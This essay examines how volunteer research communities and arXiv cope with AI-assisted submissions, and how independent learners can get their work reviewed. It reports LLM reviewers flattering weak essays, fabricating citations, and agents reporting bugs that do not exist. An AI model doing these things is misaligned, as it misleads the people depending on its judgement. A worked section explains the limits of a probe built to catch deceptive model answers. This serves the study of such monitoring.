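Suppose the volunteers in a small community have ten hours a week for close reading, and each write-up takes two hours to read. Five write-ups arrive every week, two of which are sound, and the volunteers read them all. Then people start using LLMs to produce another 45 a week, none of which are sound, spending ten minutes on each. The volunteers would need 90 hours to read what took seven and a half hours to produce.

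The volunteers could glance at all 50 write-ups for three minutes each, which would leave time for 3.75 close readings. If glancing still let them eliminate three-quarters of the unsound write-ups, 14 would remain, and they would read a sound one about every two weeks. If polished writing made glancing useless, their choices would be random, and they would read a sound one about every seven weeks. In that case, they would do better to skip the glances and closely read five at random.

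In that last case, a sound write-up has about a 10% chance of getting a close reading. The real loss is probably smaller, because some AI-assisted work has value and a volunteer can stop reading at the first fatal error.

In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Boboris thinks AI tools contribute to the increase, partly by making research faster, so the extra papers aren't necessarily bad.

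Genuine independent learners may suffer most, because their lack of an affiliation is becoming a warning sign. engrXiv (2025), a preprint server for engineering, complained that AI-generated submissions often came from "so-called 'independent researchers'" who might not be real people. It said the number of these submissions was contributing to burnout among its volunteer moderators. Moderators who have seen many such papers will probably be less patient with the next unaffiliated author, even one who wrote the paper without AI.

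### What communities now forbid or label

The *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from using any AI-produced text. Since early 2026, established users have had to put such text in a labelled block that names the model. They can still do research with an LLM and describe the findings in their own words.

The moderators' main reason, that readers want to know what the author believes and why, also applies to chat. If someone questions a sentence that an LLM wrote, the author may discover that they don't agree with it. Similarly, if a volunteer on Discord asks why a learner chose a baseline, and the learner pastes the question into an LLM and posts the answer, that answer may not be the learner's own reason.

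Some users complained that the rule treats careful work like junk. One, who was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, dictated drafts, had Claude clean up the transcripts and then edited the result. They hadn't noticed any loss of quality. Later they reread the cleaned-up transcripts, found them "basically useless" for other readers and began rewriting everything by hand. They mostly blamed their own dictation, but it had taken them a long time to notice that fluent text on a subject they knew well didn't explain enough.

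LessWrong enforces the rule with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Some new users insisted that they hadn't used AI, so Ruby looked for human writing that Pangram would wrongly flag (*I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty using the LessWrong corpus*, 2026). Pangram flagged none of the 1,226 pre-2020 passages Ruby tested, which were chosen because they seemed likely to cause mistakes. It flagged 74% of a sample of new users' submissions from 2026, up from 16% in 2024. For established users, the share rose from 3% to 6%.

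False accusations therefore seem rare, at least for passages of 100 to 1,000 words like those Ruby used. Testing the detector on old passages doesn't measure how much AI writing it misses, and a two-line chat message may be too short to classify. A flag also isn't evidence that the research is wrong.

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, first asked authors to disclose AI writing themselves. People who had hardly used AI added unnecessary notices, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July 2026 the moderators replaced disclosure with automatic labels, also based on Pangram, ranging from none to "~Entirely AI Written". Readers can use the labels to decide whether to spend time on a post.

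DeepLearning.AI, which teaches machine learning online, prohibits "AI slop" on its forum. This includes vague stories without technical depth and unedited LLM output that doesn't invite technical discussion. Moderators have to judge whether a post is useful, which takes longer than running a detector, but usefulness matters more than who wrote the post.

EleutherAI keeps its rules inside its Discord server, where outsiders can't easily compare them with these. Its long-standing request that newcomers observe first probably discourages some people from posting AI-written theories, but people whose LLM has told them they are brilliant are unlikely to think the request applies to them.

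### arXiv's penalties and what they miss

arXiv has more power over authors than any chat community. Under the policy it clarified in 2026, it can suspend them for a year if a paper contains clear evidence that they didn't check an LLM's output. Steinn Sigurðsson, its scientific director, gave examples to CERN Courier (2026). They include citations to papers that don't exist and comments the model left behind, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. After the year is up, authors can ask to return, but some will first have to submit work that has passed peer review, typically three times.

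According to 404 Media, arXiv reasons that if authors didn't check the LLM's output, readers "can't trust anything in the paper". This is a sensible rule for people with limited time, though a little too strong, since a paper with one false reference can still contain a correct experiment. A chat volunteer can apply a similar rule by looking up two references and ending the review if one doesn't exist.

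Authors who remove these traces will escape the penalty, however weak their argument. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Sigurðsson acknowledges that detection tools don't stay useful for long, because AI improves and authors adapt.

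On 1 October 2026 arXiv also temporarily limited each author to two new submissions a month. It still received about 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the limit's effect, but a per-author limit can't stop thousands of newcomers from submitting one paper each. In 2025 Ginsparg told Singh that the rise in rejected papers came mainly from new submitters.

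A restriction meant to reduce LLM-generated papers can miss most of them. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that hadn't already passed peer review, citing the amount of LLM-generated content among them. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, found that LLM-generated text was more common in review articles than in other papers, but that the other papers were so numerous that they included almost six times as many LLM-generated ones. The restriction could also halve the number of papers in the Computers and Society subfield.

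A chat community that banned grand theories of consciousness could make the same mistake. It would remove an annoying category of posts but miss most of the AI-written work, which might be ordinary-looking experiments.

arXiv's moderators can reject a paper but don't give its author feedback, so an independent learner whose paper they turn down still needs someone to explain what is wrong with it. Singh also suggests that first-time submitters should need an endorsement from a person who can vouch for their reasoning, where an institutional email address has often been enough. That would be fairer to people outside universities, provided they can find such a person. Many would presumably look in the same chat communities, and the volunteers there would have even more to read.

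### When the AI is right

The case against dismissing AI-written work has become much stronger since eggsyntax warned readers not to reject an idea just because an LLM had helped with it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than any group of volunteers could read, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

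They could do this because the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms or from what the proof has already established. People still have to check that the final theorem means what it should and that nobody has added an extra assumption, but those parts are tiny compared with the whole proof. They don't have to trust the author or understand most of the proof.

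Interpretability claims usually can't be settled like this. Suppose an LLM writes a polished report claiming that one feature inside a model detects deception. A computer can rerun the code and confirm the numbers, but that doesn't establish that the feature detects deception. Perhaps the deceptive sentences in the test were also longer, or the feature responds just as strongly to fiction. Someone has to think of these alternatives and test them, as Riggs did with the dollar-sign feature. Even if the claim passes many tests, it could still fail the next one.

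The learner can still make part of the work easy to check by publishing code that recreates every graph. The volunteer then doesn't have to wonder whether the numbers are real and can spend the time interpreting them.

Before LessWrong introduced its labelled blocks, one user argued that the blocks would group careful automated alignment research with naive chatbot essays, and that its authors would go elsewhere. A moderator replied that LLMs couldn't yet do such research by themselves at a reasonable cost. The moderator added that if an LLM did produce something good, a human expert could verify it and write it up, or use their reputation to get people to read it.

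The moderator's solution works for people who know an expert. An independent learner with a good AI-assisted result often doesn't know one, and that was already the difficulty before LLMs. Labels at least let volunteers avoid text they don't want to read, but a volunteer who skips every labelled post will sometimes miss a correct result.

### AI systems as first reviewers

An LLM can read a whole write-up and its code without using volunteers' time, so it is an obvious first reviewer. Trials that readers reported in the comments on eggsyntax's post suggest that an LLM's specific objections are useful but its overall verdict is much less reliable.

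One commenter tried the recommended prompt on their own "crank-flavored" essay, which argued that ageing largely results from a trade-off that protects against cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's review called the essay masterful and scientifically valid "to a very large extent". GPT-5 Thinking rated its novelty as moderate and recommended correcting several overgeneralisations. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 7 out of 10 for validity but only 2 for novelty, and pointed out that naked mole rats resist cancer and live exceptionally long, which contradicts a strict trade-off. The commenter thought Claude's review came closest to their own opinion.

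The objection about mole rats is more useful than any of the scores. The author can look up mole rats and then either answer the objection or change the theory, but has no way to act on a 7 out of 10.

Another commenter spent hours getting LLMs to rewrite a huge text that the commenter described as AI slop. GPT-5 Pro ranked it above several well-known essays, but it failed when the prompt described the task as filtering out spam from cranks. The result seems to have depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the text.

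Some readers reduce the flattery by presenting the work as somebody else's. One let the LLM assume they were evaluating a grant application that they were actually about to submit. Even with the neutrally worded prompt, eggsyntax found Gemini too willing to flatter and planned to stop recommending it. These were informal trials of 2025 models, often on a single text, and newer models may well do better. Anyone who relies on a model could first test whether it finds a known serious error in a project.

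LLMs can also cite earlier research that doesn't exist, which wastes a beginner's time. Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, checked 100 references from specialised academic search tools and found that almost none were invented. Tools such as Elicit and Undermind retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. But they sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, so the beginner still has to check the paper.

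According to one commenter, it is better for learners to ask an LLM to search for earlier work than to ask whether their idea is new, because LLMs readily agree that it is. A thorough search that finds nothing is more informative than that agreement. An LLM search might have helped Cunningham's team find the papers on sparsity that Scott later listed under their announcement.

Perhaps the best use for an AI reviewer is to look for bugs, since chat volunteers seldom open the code. A commenter from Coordinal, which uses AI agents for research, described telling the agents to assume that any surprising result comes from a bug and to keep debugging until they find it, but warned that this instruction isn't enough on its own. An agent told to find a bug may report one that isn't there, so the learner should ask for a small test that fails because of the reported bug.

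Eggsyntax suggests that people asking for comments link to the LLM's evaluation so that others can repeat it. A favourable evaluation won't impress many volunteers, because the author could have tried ten prompts and posted the most favourable answer. Volunteers will probably learn more from the LLM's strongest objection and the experiment the author ran to answer it.

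## How to ask for review, and what makes people answer

Learners who have tested a result and still want a person to look at it need to write a message that a busy stranger will answer. Communities have few written rules for such requests. EleutherAI asks newcomers in its FAQ to observe first, LessWrong restricts AI-written posts, and Neuronpedia directs quick questions to Slack and bugs to GitHub. The rest is mostly advice from experienced people or customs members learn by watching each other. Evidence supports some of these practices, but nearly all of it comes from people asking for something easier than a research review.

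### Reading the channel first

EleutherAI's request to observe first makes sense in other communities too, because a channel can suit one kind of message but not another. For example, someone posted links to the new Mech Interp Discord in EleutherAI's alignment-general channel, according to a comment under *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects*, but the projects themselves needed a separate server.

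Old messages may contain the answer to a learner's question. Shi and colleagues noticed that some questions in developers' Gitter chats got no reply because people had already answered many similar ones. A learner can also count the replies to each of the last twenty requests for review. If eight requests got none, it is normal for a request in that community to go unanswered.

Timing may matter too. About 30% of the unanswered questions in the Gitter sample interrupted a busy conversation about something else, so Shi and colleagues advise people to wait until the conversation ends. This is reasonable, but they don't report how many of the answered questions also interrupted a conversation, so bad timing may not be why the others went unanswered.

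They also found that the Gitter chats were busiest on weekdays and quietest from 1:00 to 6:00 UTC. An AI safety server may be busy at different hours, since 1:00 UTC is early evening in California, where many of the field's researchers live.

### Asking a channel or asking one person

People customarily post publicly before messaging individuals, though EleutherAI's FAQ invites newcomers to message the leader of a project that interests them. A public question doesn't pressure one person to answer, and other members can correct a bad answer. But everyone may leave the question to somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

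In a study published in 2000, Patrick Markey tested whether the number of people in a chat room affects how quickly someone gets help. According to *Electronic Helping Behavior* (Blair, Thompson and Wuensch, 2005), Markey's assistant visited 400 chat rooms over 30 days, each with 2 to 19 other people present, and asked how to look up a profile. Help took longer to arrive in fuller rooms when the assistant asked the whole room, but the number of people present made almost no difference when the assistant asked one person by name.

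Markey didn't randomly assign room sizes, so fuller rooms may have been slower for other reasons, such as more conversations running at once. The question was also one any regular user could answer.

In a randomised experiment, Blair and colleagues emailed 400 graduate students, posing as a fellow student who couldn't find the university library's web address. Each email appeared to go to the recipient alone, or to 1, 14 or 49 other people as well. Of the students who saw at most one other name, 36% replied, compared with 14% of those who saw 14 or 49. The reply rates for 14 and 49 other names did not differ significantly.

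A learner mainly wants to know whether anyone will reply. If n people in a channel could answer, and each independently has a chance p of doing so, the chance of at least one reply is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each suitable person in a channel has a 14% chance of replying, a channel with 15 of them gives a 90% chance of a reply, compared with 36% for a private message. With three suitable people the two are equal, and with one or two the private message is better. The real chances must be much lower for someone who wants a result checked, because that takes much longer than the few seconds needed to find a library's web address. Total membership still matters little, because the chance of a reply depends on the number of suitable people, and a server with 20,000 members may have only two who have used the learner's method.

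The formula assumes that people don't influence each other. *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) reanalysed a well-known review of more than 50 experiments on whether bystanders help. Individuals were less likely to help when others were present. But when bystanders couldn't see or talk to each other, the chance that at least one person helped was higher for groups (89%) than for people alone (82%). When bystanders could see or talk to each other, that chance didn't change with group size.

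Stalder also checked three studies of online requests, including the library experiment, and found that larger groups were more likely to produce at least one helper. Email recipients usually can't tell whether anyone else has answered, but members of a chat channel can see that a message has gone two days without a reply, and may decide that it isn't worth answering. A large audience therefore probably helps less in chat than in email.

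Greeting people by name seems to make them more likely to answer. Fatkin and Lansdown (2017), in *[Insert name here]*, had 176 students ask Facebook friends to fill in a ten-minute survey, and randomly decided how many friends each student wrote to and whether to greet them by name. Of the friends greeted by name, 23% responded, compared with 12% of the others.

Without names, the response rate fell from 19% when a student wrote to one friend to 8% when the student wrote to nine, but with names it stayed at about 20% or more for every group size. This resembles Markey's result, but Fatkin and Lansdown found no significant interaction between the use of names and group size. The students were also writing to friends, and a researcher may be less pleased when a stranger tags them.

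Naming someone makes sense when there is an obvious reason, such as when they wrote the code the learner is using or raised a similar objection last week. For a question about a paper, the first author is usually a better choice than the famous researcher listed last, because the first author probably ran the experiments and gets fewer messages.

A private message works less well if it looks mass-produced. In another experiment that Blair and colleagues describe, people were no more likely to answer a survey request when it seemed to be sent only to them, perhaps because people assume that surveys go to many recipients. A learner who pastes the same request into ten direct messages may get fewer answers for the same reason, and if several people answer, they will have spent time on the same question.

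### Writing the request

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda advised people sending cold emails to assume that the reader is busy and could stop at any point, and so to be as concise as possible. In a chat channel, the reader can stop even sooner because the next message is already on the screen. The question should therefore come first, and long explanations can go in a thread.

Another piece of advice is to ask one answerable question. Someone who knows the method can answer "Is this a fair baseline?" between meetings. Answering "Any thoughts?" takes longer, because the helper first has to work out what the project claims and which part is in doubt.

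A learner may ask about the baseline when the real mistake is in the data. Stating the claim and the evidence lets readers notice problems the learner didn't ask about. The evidence should include the number of cases, the result of a simple alternative, and a few randomly chosen examples, since learners tend to pick the examples that look best.

Shi and colleagues recommend including example code when asking for help. They describe a developer who couldn't get rid of unwanted quotation marks on a web page. The person trying to help couldn't understand what was happening and had to ask for a working example. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work on Stack Overflow to support their advice, but they didn't measure whether Gitter questions with code got more replies.

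For research, the most useful code is probably a short notebook that opens in a browser and prints the numbers in the message. Few people will spend an evening installing software for a stranger, and running a stranger's code on your own computer isn't very safe. The learner should open the notebook from a fresh account first, because most people who click the link will give up if they have to request access.

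A learner should also say specifically what an AI system did, since "I used AI" could mean anything from correcting the grammar to inventing the hypothesis. If a helper knows that an LLM wrote the code that calculates the main result, they can check that code first. LessWrong has a written rule about disclosing AI use in posts, but in chat disclosure is often just a courtesy.

### A probe with 94% accuracy

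Suppose a learner wants to detect when a language model answers deceptively. The learner trains a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to decide whether to flag an answer. They test it on 900 honest answers and 100 deceptive ones, and it gets 94% of them right.

Suppose a learner posts, "I built a lie detector for LLMs and it's 94% accurate! Would love feedback." The best reply to this message is a question, such as how many of the answers were deceptive. A less careful reader might just write "Nice work!" Even if someone does ask the question, they may be offline by the time the learner responds.

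The missing counts change how impressive the result looks:

| | Flagged as deceptive | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 10 | 890 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that the probe classifies correctly:

(50 + 890) / 1,000 = 94%

But a program that always answers "honest" would score 90% without looking at the model at all. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure here, because it averages the success rates on deceptive and honest answers:

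½ × (50/100 + 890/900) ≈ 74%

The program that always answers "honest" gets 50% on this measure, so the probe has learned something, but it still misses half the lies. With only 100 deceptive answers in the test, its true detection rate could easily be 40% or 60%.

Working this out takes the learner a few minutes, and the better message includes it:

> Is my probe detecting lies, or only the instruction to lie? I trained it on one layer of a small open model. On 900 honest and 100 deceptive answers it hadn't seen before, it caught 50 of the deceptive ones and raised 10 false alarms. That's 94% accuracy, compared with 90% for always answering "honest", and about 74% balanced accuracy. Only the prompts for the deceptive answers told the model to lie. What control would separate the two explanations? This notebook reproduces the counts in two minutes and shows ten random answers of each kind.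 An LLM wrote the plotting code, and I wrote the rest.

Someone who has worked with probes can now give a useful reply in three sentences: "Tell the model to lie about geography but answer everything else truthfully, then ask it about chemistry. The chemistry answers will be honest, but the prompt will still contain an instruction to lie. If the probe flags many of them, it is probably detecting the instruction rather than lying."

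Another reader might notice a problem the learner didn't ask about. In the test, one answer in ten was deceptive, but in ordinary use it might be one in a thousand. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 would be deceptive, and the probe would catch about 50 of them. It would also flag about 1,110 honest answers at the same false-alarm rate, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be correct.

Both replies depend only on the message. Neither helper has opened the notebook, so their advice assumes that the learner's counts are right.

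### Reading silence

The better message may still get no reply. Several studies of other online communities have found that technical questions often go unanswered. *GitHub Discussions* (2021) covers early use of a forum attached to software projects, and *An Empirical Study on the Characteristics of Question-Answering Process on Developer Forums* (2019) covers forums for developers who use services from Twitter, eBay and Google's AdWords.

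Two more studies use Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. *REStack* (2026) collects questions about reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a finished product works. *A deep learning-based approach for identifying unresolved questions on Stack Exchange* (2023) includes the network's data science site. The table compares their figures with those from Gitter.

| Where people asked | Questions counted | What happened |
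|---|---|---|
| Gitter chats for eight software projects | 749 | 24% got no answer |
| GitHub Discussions, started by ordinary users | About 6,400 | 24% got no response |
| Reverse engineering, on Stack Exchange and Stack Overflow | 12,293 | 20% got no answer, and 44.5% got one that the asker accepted |
| Data Science Stack Exchange | 28,768 | 34% resolved |
| Twitter, eBay and AdWords developer forums | 46,809 | 47% got no answer |

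Reverse engineering is perhaps the closest of these subjects to interpretability, since both involve working out what an opaque system does. Many reverse engineering questions got answers but none that the asker accepted, so counting replies alone can be misleading. On the company forums, almost half of the questions went unanswered even though the companies' own teams were there to help.

Requests for review take more work to answer than most of these questions, so silence is probably at least as common. There are no comparable published figures for AI safety servers. *Discord Unveiled* explains that researchers have studied Discord relatively little because its data is hard to get. In an afternoon, a server's moderators could check how many of the last 100 requests for review got replies, without publishing anyone's messages.

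Silence is therefore only weak evidence that the work is bad. If five people in a channel could judge the probe and each had a 14% chance of replying, the learner would get no answer 47% of the time, even if all five thought the project was excellent.

How long to wait depends on the platform. On GitHub Discussions, the median response time was about four hours for people involved in the project and 8.5 hours for other users, while replies on Gitter usually came within minutes. For a research question on Discord or Slack, two or three days seems fair, since the right person may be asleep or busy with a deadline. After that, the researcher can repost a shorter version once or send it to one person with a clear connection to the work.

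If several requests go unanswered in a channel where similar ones get answers, the message is probably the first thing to fix. A friend outside the field can say whether the learner's question is clear, even though they can't judge the probe.

### Reading emoji, praise and objections

A thumbs-up means that someone saw the message and felt friendly towards it, whether they read every number or only the first line. Ten thumbs-ups don't amount to ten reviews, but the people who reacted are good candidates for a follow-up question because they have already shown some interest.

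Brief praise like "Cool result!" is only slightly informative, because it doesn't reveal whether the person checked anything and is easier to write than an objection. The learner can thank them and ask which part of the result they trust least. "I ran the notebook and got 74% too" is much better evidence, although it only confirms that the code produces that number.

A one-line objection is often the most useful reply a learner will get, though it can feel like a dismissal, especially after weeks of work. "Isn't it just detecting the instruction?", for example, suggests an experiment. Before defending the probe, the learner should work out what result they would expect if the objection were right, then run the test. If the objection is too vague for that, they can ask what evidence would change the reviewer's mind.

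The objection may also be wrong. Shi and colleagues saw developers suggest fixes that failed because the developers weren't very familiar with the technology. On Twitter's developer forum, about 13% of questions answered by the company's own team drew follow-up questions, compared with about 65% of those answered by other developers. The team may have given better answers or taken more straightforward questions. It's worth checking whether the person objecting has worked on the subject, though experts can be wrong too.

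It is customary to report back afterwards, but people easily forget once they have their answer. In the longest type of conversation in the Gitter sample, which lasted an hour on average, the person who asked kept reporting that suggestions had failed, so the helpers knew to keep trying until somebody found one that worked.

Research experiments take longer, so the report may come days later. Suppose the learner runs the chemistry test and the probe flags 60 of 100 honest answers. They should post that number in the original thread, say that the probe seems to respond mostly to the instruction, and thank the person who suggested the test. The helper learns that the suggestion was useful, and anyone who later searches the server for deception probes will find the failed result next to the 94%.

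## What close reading finds that a chat reply misses

A close reader can test what someone replying in chat takes on trust, including whether a learner has interpreted their numbers correctly. In a 2024 dispute, for example, critics ran other researchers' code, one of those researchers replied in public, and readers found problems on both sides.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argued that LLMs represent hierarchies such as "animal" and "mammal" with a simple geometry. The paper won first prize at a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. A later LessWrong post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reported similar pictures for meaningless categories.

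### Animals, mammals and right angles

To choose the next token, an LLM turns the text so far into a list of numbers and compares it with a fixed list for each possible token, called the token's unembedding vector. Gemma-2B, the small Google model in the main experiments, has about 256,000 tokens, each with an unembedding vector of 2,048 numbers.

A vector can be pictured as an arrow. Park and colleagues collected the tokens that belong to a concept, such as "dog" and "tiger" for mammals, and estimated one arrow, ℓ, for the whole concept. Ideally, every mammal token reaches equally far along the mammal arrow, and all other tokens score zero. Their main claim was:

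ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)

The symbol ⊥ means "orthogonal", or at right angles. The arrow for "mammal" is the arrow for "animal" plus an extra step at right angles to it. Someone could then push a model towards talking about animals without changing whether it prefers mammals or birds. The researchers also predicted that categories such as mammals, birds and fish would form the corners of a triangle, or of a simplex, its equivalent in more dimensions.

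"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" proves that the right angles must exist if a model has arrows that change one concept without disturbing others. Whether real models have such arrows has to be tested by experiment. The paper tests more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

### What whitening does to the angles

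Before measuring any angles, Park and colleagues "whitened" the vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the original vector for token y, and E[γ] is the average over all tokens. Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which records how much each component of the vectors varies and which components rise and fall together. The formula centres the cloud of token vectors, then stretches or squeezes it until it has the same spread in every direction.

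Dividing each number by its spread can change the angles between arrows a lot. Suppose the tokens' first number typically varies by 10 and their second by 1, with no correlation between them. The arrows (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, but after the division they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

The researchers had a good reason to whiten. The model's predictions stay the same if its two sets of vectors go through matching transformations, so the original angles have no special status. But when they skipped whitening, the predicted right angles disappeared. That result fits both their view that whitening reveals the structure and the critics' suspicion that whitening creates it.

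The number of dimensions matters too. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. To calculate it for two arrows of length 1, you multiply their matching numbers and add up the products. For random arrows, about half the products are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The average cosine is 0, and its standard deviation in n dimensions is:

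1/√n = 1/√2,048 ≈ 0.022

About 95% of random pairs of vectors in Gemma's space are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle, so a right angle between two concepts is weak evidence that they have any particular relationship.

### Emotions and nonsense

The critics ran the researchers' public code on two new sets of words from ChatGPT. One set contained words for six emotions. The other contained five meaningless categories of roughly 100 words each, the first of which began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

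The critics expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but the joy words looked unrelated to sadness. Nonsense categories produced much the same right angles and simplices as the animal categories. In a longer version of the critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they replaced the model's trained vectors with random numbers and still got the same patterns. Random numbers contain no information about animals, so these plots couldn't show that Gemma had learned a hierarchy.

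The result depends on overlap between the word lists as well as on high dimensions, since every word on the mammal list is also on the animal list. If the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" were unrelated and equally long, the cosine in the main claim would be about −0.71, because subtracting the animal vector leaves a vector that points partly away from it.

The critics illustrated this with invented categories. Suppose three tokens have the whitened vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). All three are "bleggs", and the first is also a "lant". The average blegg is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and the difference between the lant and the average blegg is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them up gives:

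(⅓ × ⅔) − (⅓ × ⅓) − (⅓ × ⅓) = 0

When each category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, the example gives an exact right angle between meaningless categories. However, the longer post defines the blegg vector as the sum of the three vectors, (1, 1, 1), which makes the dot product −2 instead of 0. This error remained in a post written to check other people's geometry.

Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, commented under the first post that it was "a pretty compelling takedown". Conmy also looked at two WordNet experiments the critics hadn't discussed. As Conmy understood them, one showed that a straight boundary could separate a concept's words from other words after whitening, but its random baseline didn't address the critics' objection. The other showed that some related concepts stayed similar after whitening, while almost everything else was orthogonal, as the critics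 had found. The critique therefore left some evidence that Gemma groups related words together, but little for the claim about orthogonality.

### The reply and the revision

Park, the paper's first author, agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and uploaded a revised version. Park also found a mistake in the critique. The plot meant to compare sadness with joy used arrows for sadness and for all emotions, so it contained no estimate of a joy arrow.

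Park used the critics' word lists to calculate a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness. The cosine between sadness and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, an angle of about 47 degrees rather than the right angle described in the critics' caption. Joy and sadness still weren't opposites. The researchers argued that they don't have to be, because some texts make both kinds of word more likely. The critics still worried about what this meant for steering a model from one emotion to the other.

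In one of the revised paper's several new controls, the researchers gave each concept a randomly chosen parent, and the cosines moved far from zero. High dimensions therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the test is easy to pass because a random parent doesn't usually contain the child's words.

A harder control shuffled the vectors among the tokens. "Dog" might get the vector for "France", but every word on the mammal list was still on the animal list. The right angles remained after the shuffle. The critics were correct on this point, and the researchers added a proof that overlapping lists are enough to produce the effect.

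They then broke the overlap by estimating each concept from its own random 70% of words. About 30% of the words behind the mammal arrow were now missing from the animal sample. For unrelated word vectors of equal length, the expected cosine is roughly:

−0.3 / √(r − 0.4)

where r is the number of words in the parent category for each word in the child category. This gives −0.24 when the parent is twice as large and −0.19 when it is three times as large. The researchers' shuffled vectors did give cosines of around −0.2, about nine times the standard deviation for random arrows. The real vectors stayed close to 0, presumably because a missing "dog" still resembles the animals that remain.

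This is the best evidence in the revised paper because nonsense categories should fail the test. It shows that words in a real category share something also found in words left out of the sample.

Another new test is less impressive. Adding the arrow from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average and changed the balance between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. But the standard deviation for the mammal and reptile pairs was 1.22, and a change of that size multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.4. Many pairs therefore moved noticeably, and the changes cancelled out in the average.

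Park and colleagues presented the revised paper at ICLR 2025 as a talk, a format given to the top 1.8% of submissions. Choe and colleagues' slides keep the main claims unchanged and show the shuffled control beside the real results. The critique was also on the conference programme, and its abstract calls the findings "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

That claim now looks too strong. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found the geometry "real and robust", but also found it in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns from which words appear near each other. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear together in text. Nava and Wyart proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, this makes the vectors' main directions separate broad groups first, such as plants from animals, then smaller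 ones, such as birds from fish. So the geometry doesn't require a special mechanism for hierarchies inside the LLM.

The revision also left the method limited to concepts whose examples are single tokens. It therefore can't test whether a model classifies Babe Ruth as a baseball player, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out. The critics had made a similar objection about concepts such as sycophancy and truthfulness.

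### What would have fitted in a chat message

The central objection came from a commenter under the first post, who wrote that whitening tries to make vectors as orthogonal as possible, so random vectors or made-up hierarchies would probably give mostly the same results. Anyone who knew whitening could have posted that in a channel after reading a description of the method, without running any code. But it was only a prediction, and the commenter mentioned that a colleague, Euan Ong, was already running experiments to test it.

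Someone could also have questioned the choice of nonsense words just by reading the list. Nearly all the examples are names of physical things, and "penguin" and "tiger" are animals. One reader suspected that ChatGPT's choices weren't random enough and drew tokens from Gemma's vocabulary instead. These also formed simplices, but their points were closer to the centre than the animals' points. This was an early sign that real categories differ from nonsense, and finding it required running the code.

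A reader of the longer post asked why anyone would expect the nonsense plot to look different from the original animal plot. The words in the first random category had helped define both axes, so they were bound to score highly on both. The same was true of the animal plot. The reader also opened the researchers' code and found that the vertical axis seemed to be the mammal arrow with its animal part removed. If so, the two axes would be at right angles whatever the data. Someone replying in chat based on the picture would probably have missed this.

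The new controls took more work than the critics' first nonsense plots, which may have taken only an afternoon because the critics could reuse public code and settings. For the 70% test, someone had to realise that shuffling the vectors left the overlap between the lists intact, and then re-estimate hundreds of concepts. The longer post also needed proofs and new experiments.

An independent learner with the same mistake might get the one-sentence objection, but would probably have to run the experiments alone.

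### Referees miss errors too

The workshop's referees gave their top prize to a paper whose first author later agreed that it needed more baselines. Experiments at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, suggest that it is normal for referees to miss such problems.

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded mentioned two of the eight on average. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports didn't help them find more.

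Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a training workshop, a self-taught course or no training. The researchers sent them three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

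These figures may slightly understate how many errors reviewers can detect, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven more. The reviewers also had only the text, so the experiments can't show what they would have found with the data and code. Still, one reader's approval is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

More readers should catch more errors. If each reviewer independently had a 29% chance of noticing any given major error, as the first paper's average implies, three reviewers would together find about 64% of major errors. The real figure is probably lower, since some errors are hard for everyone to see.

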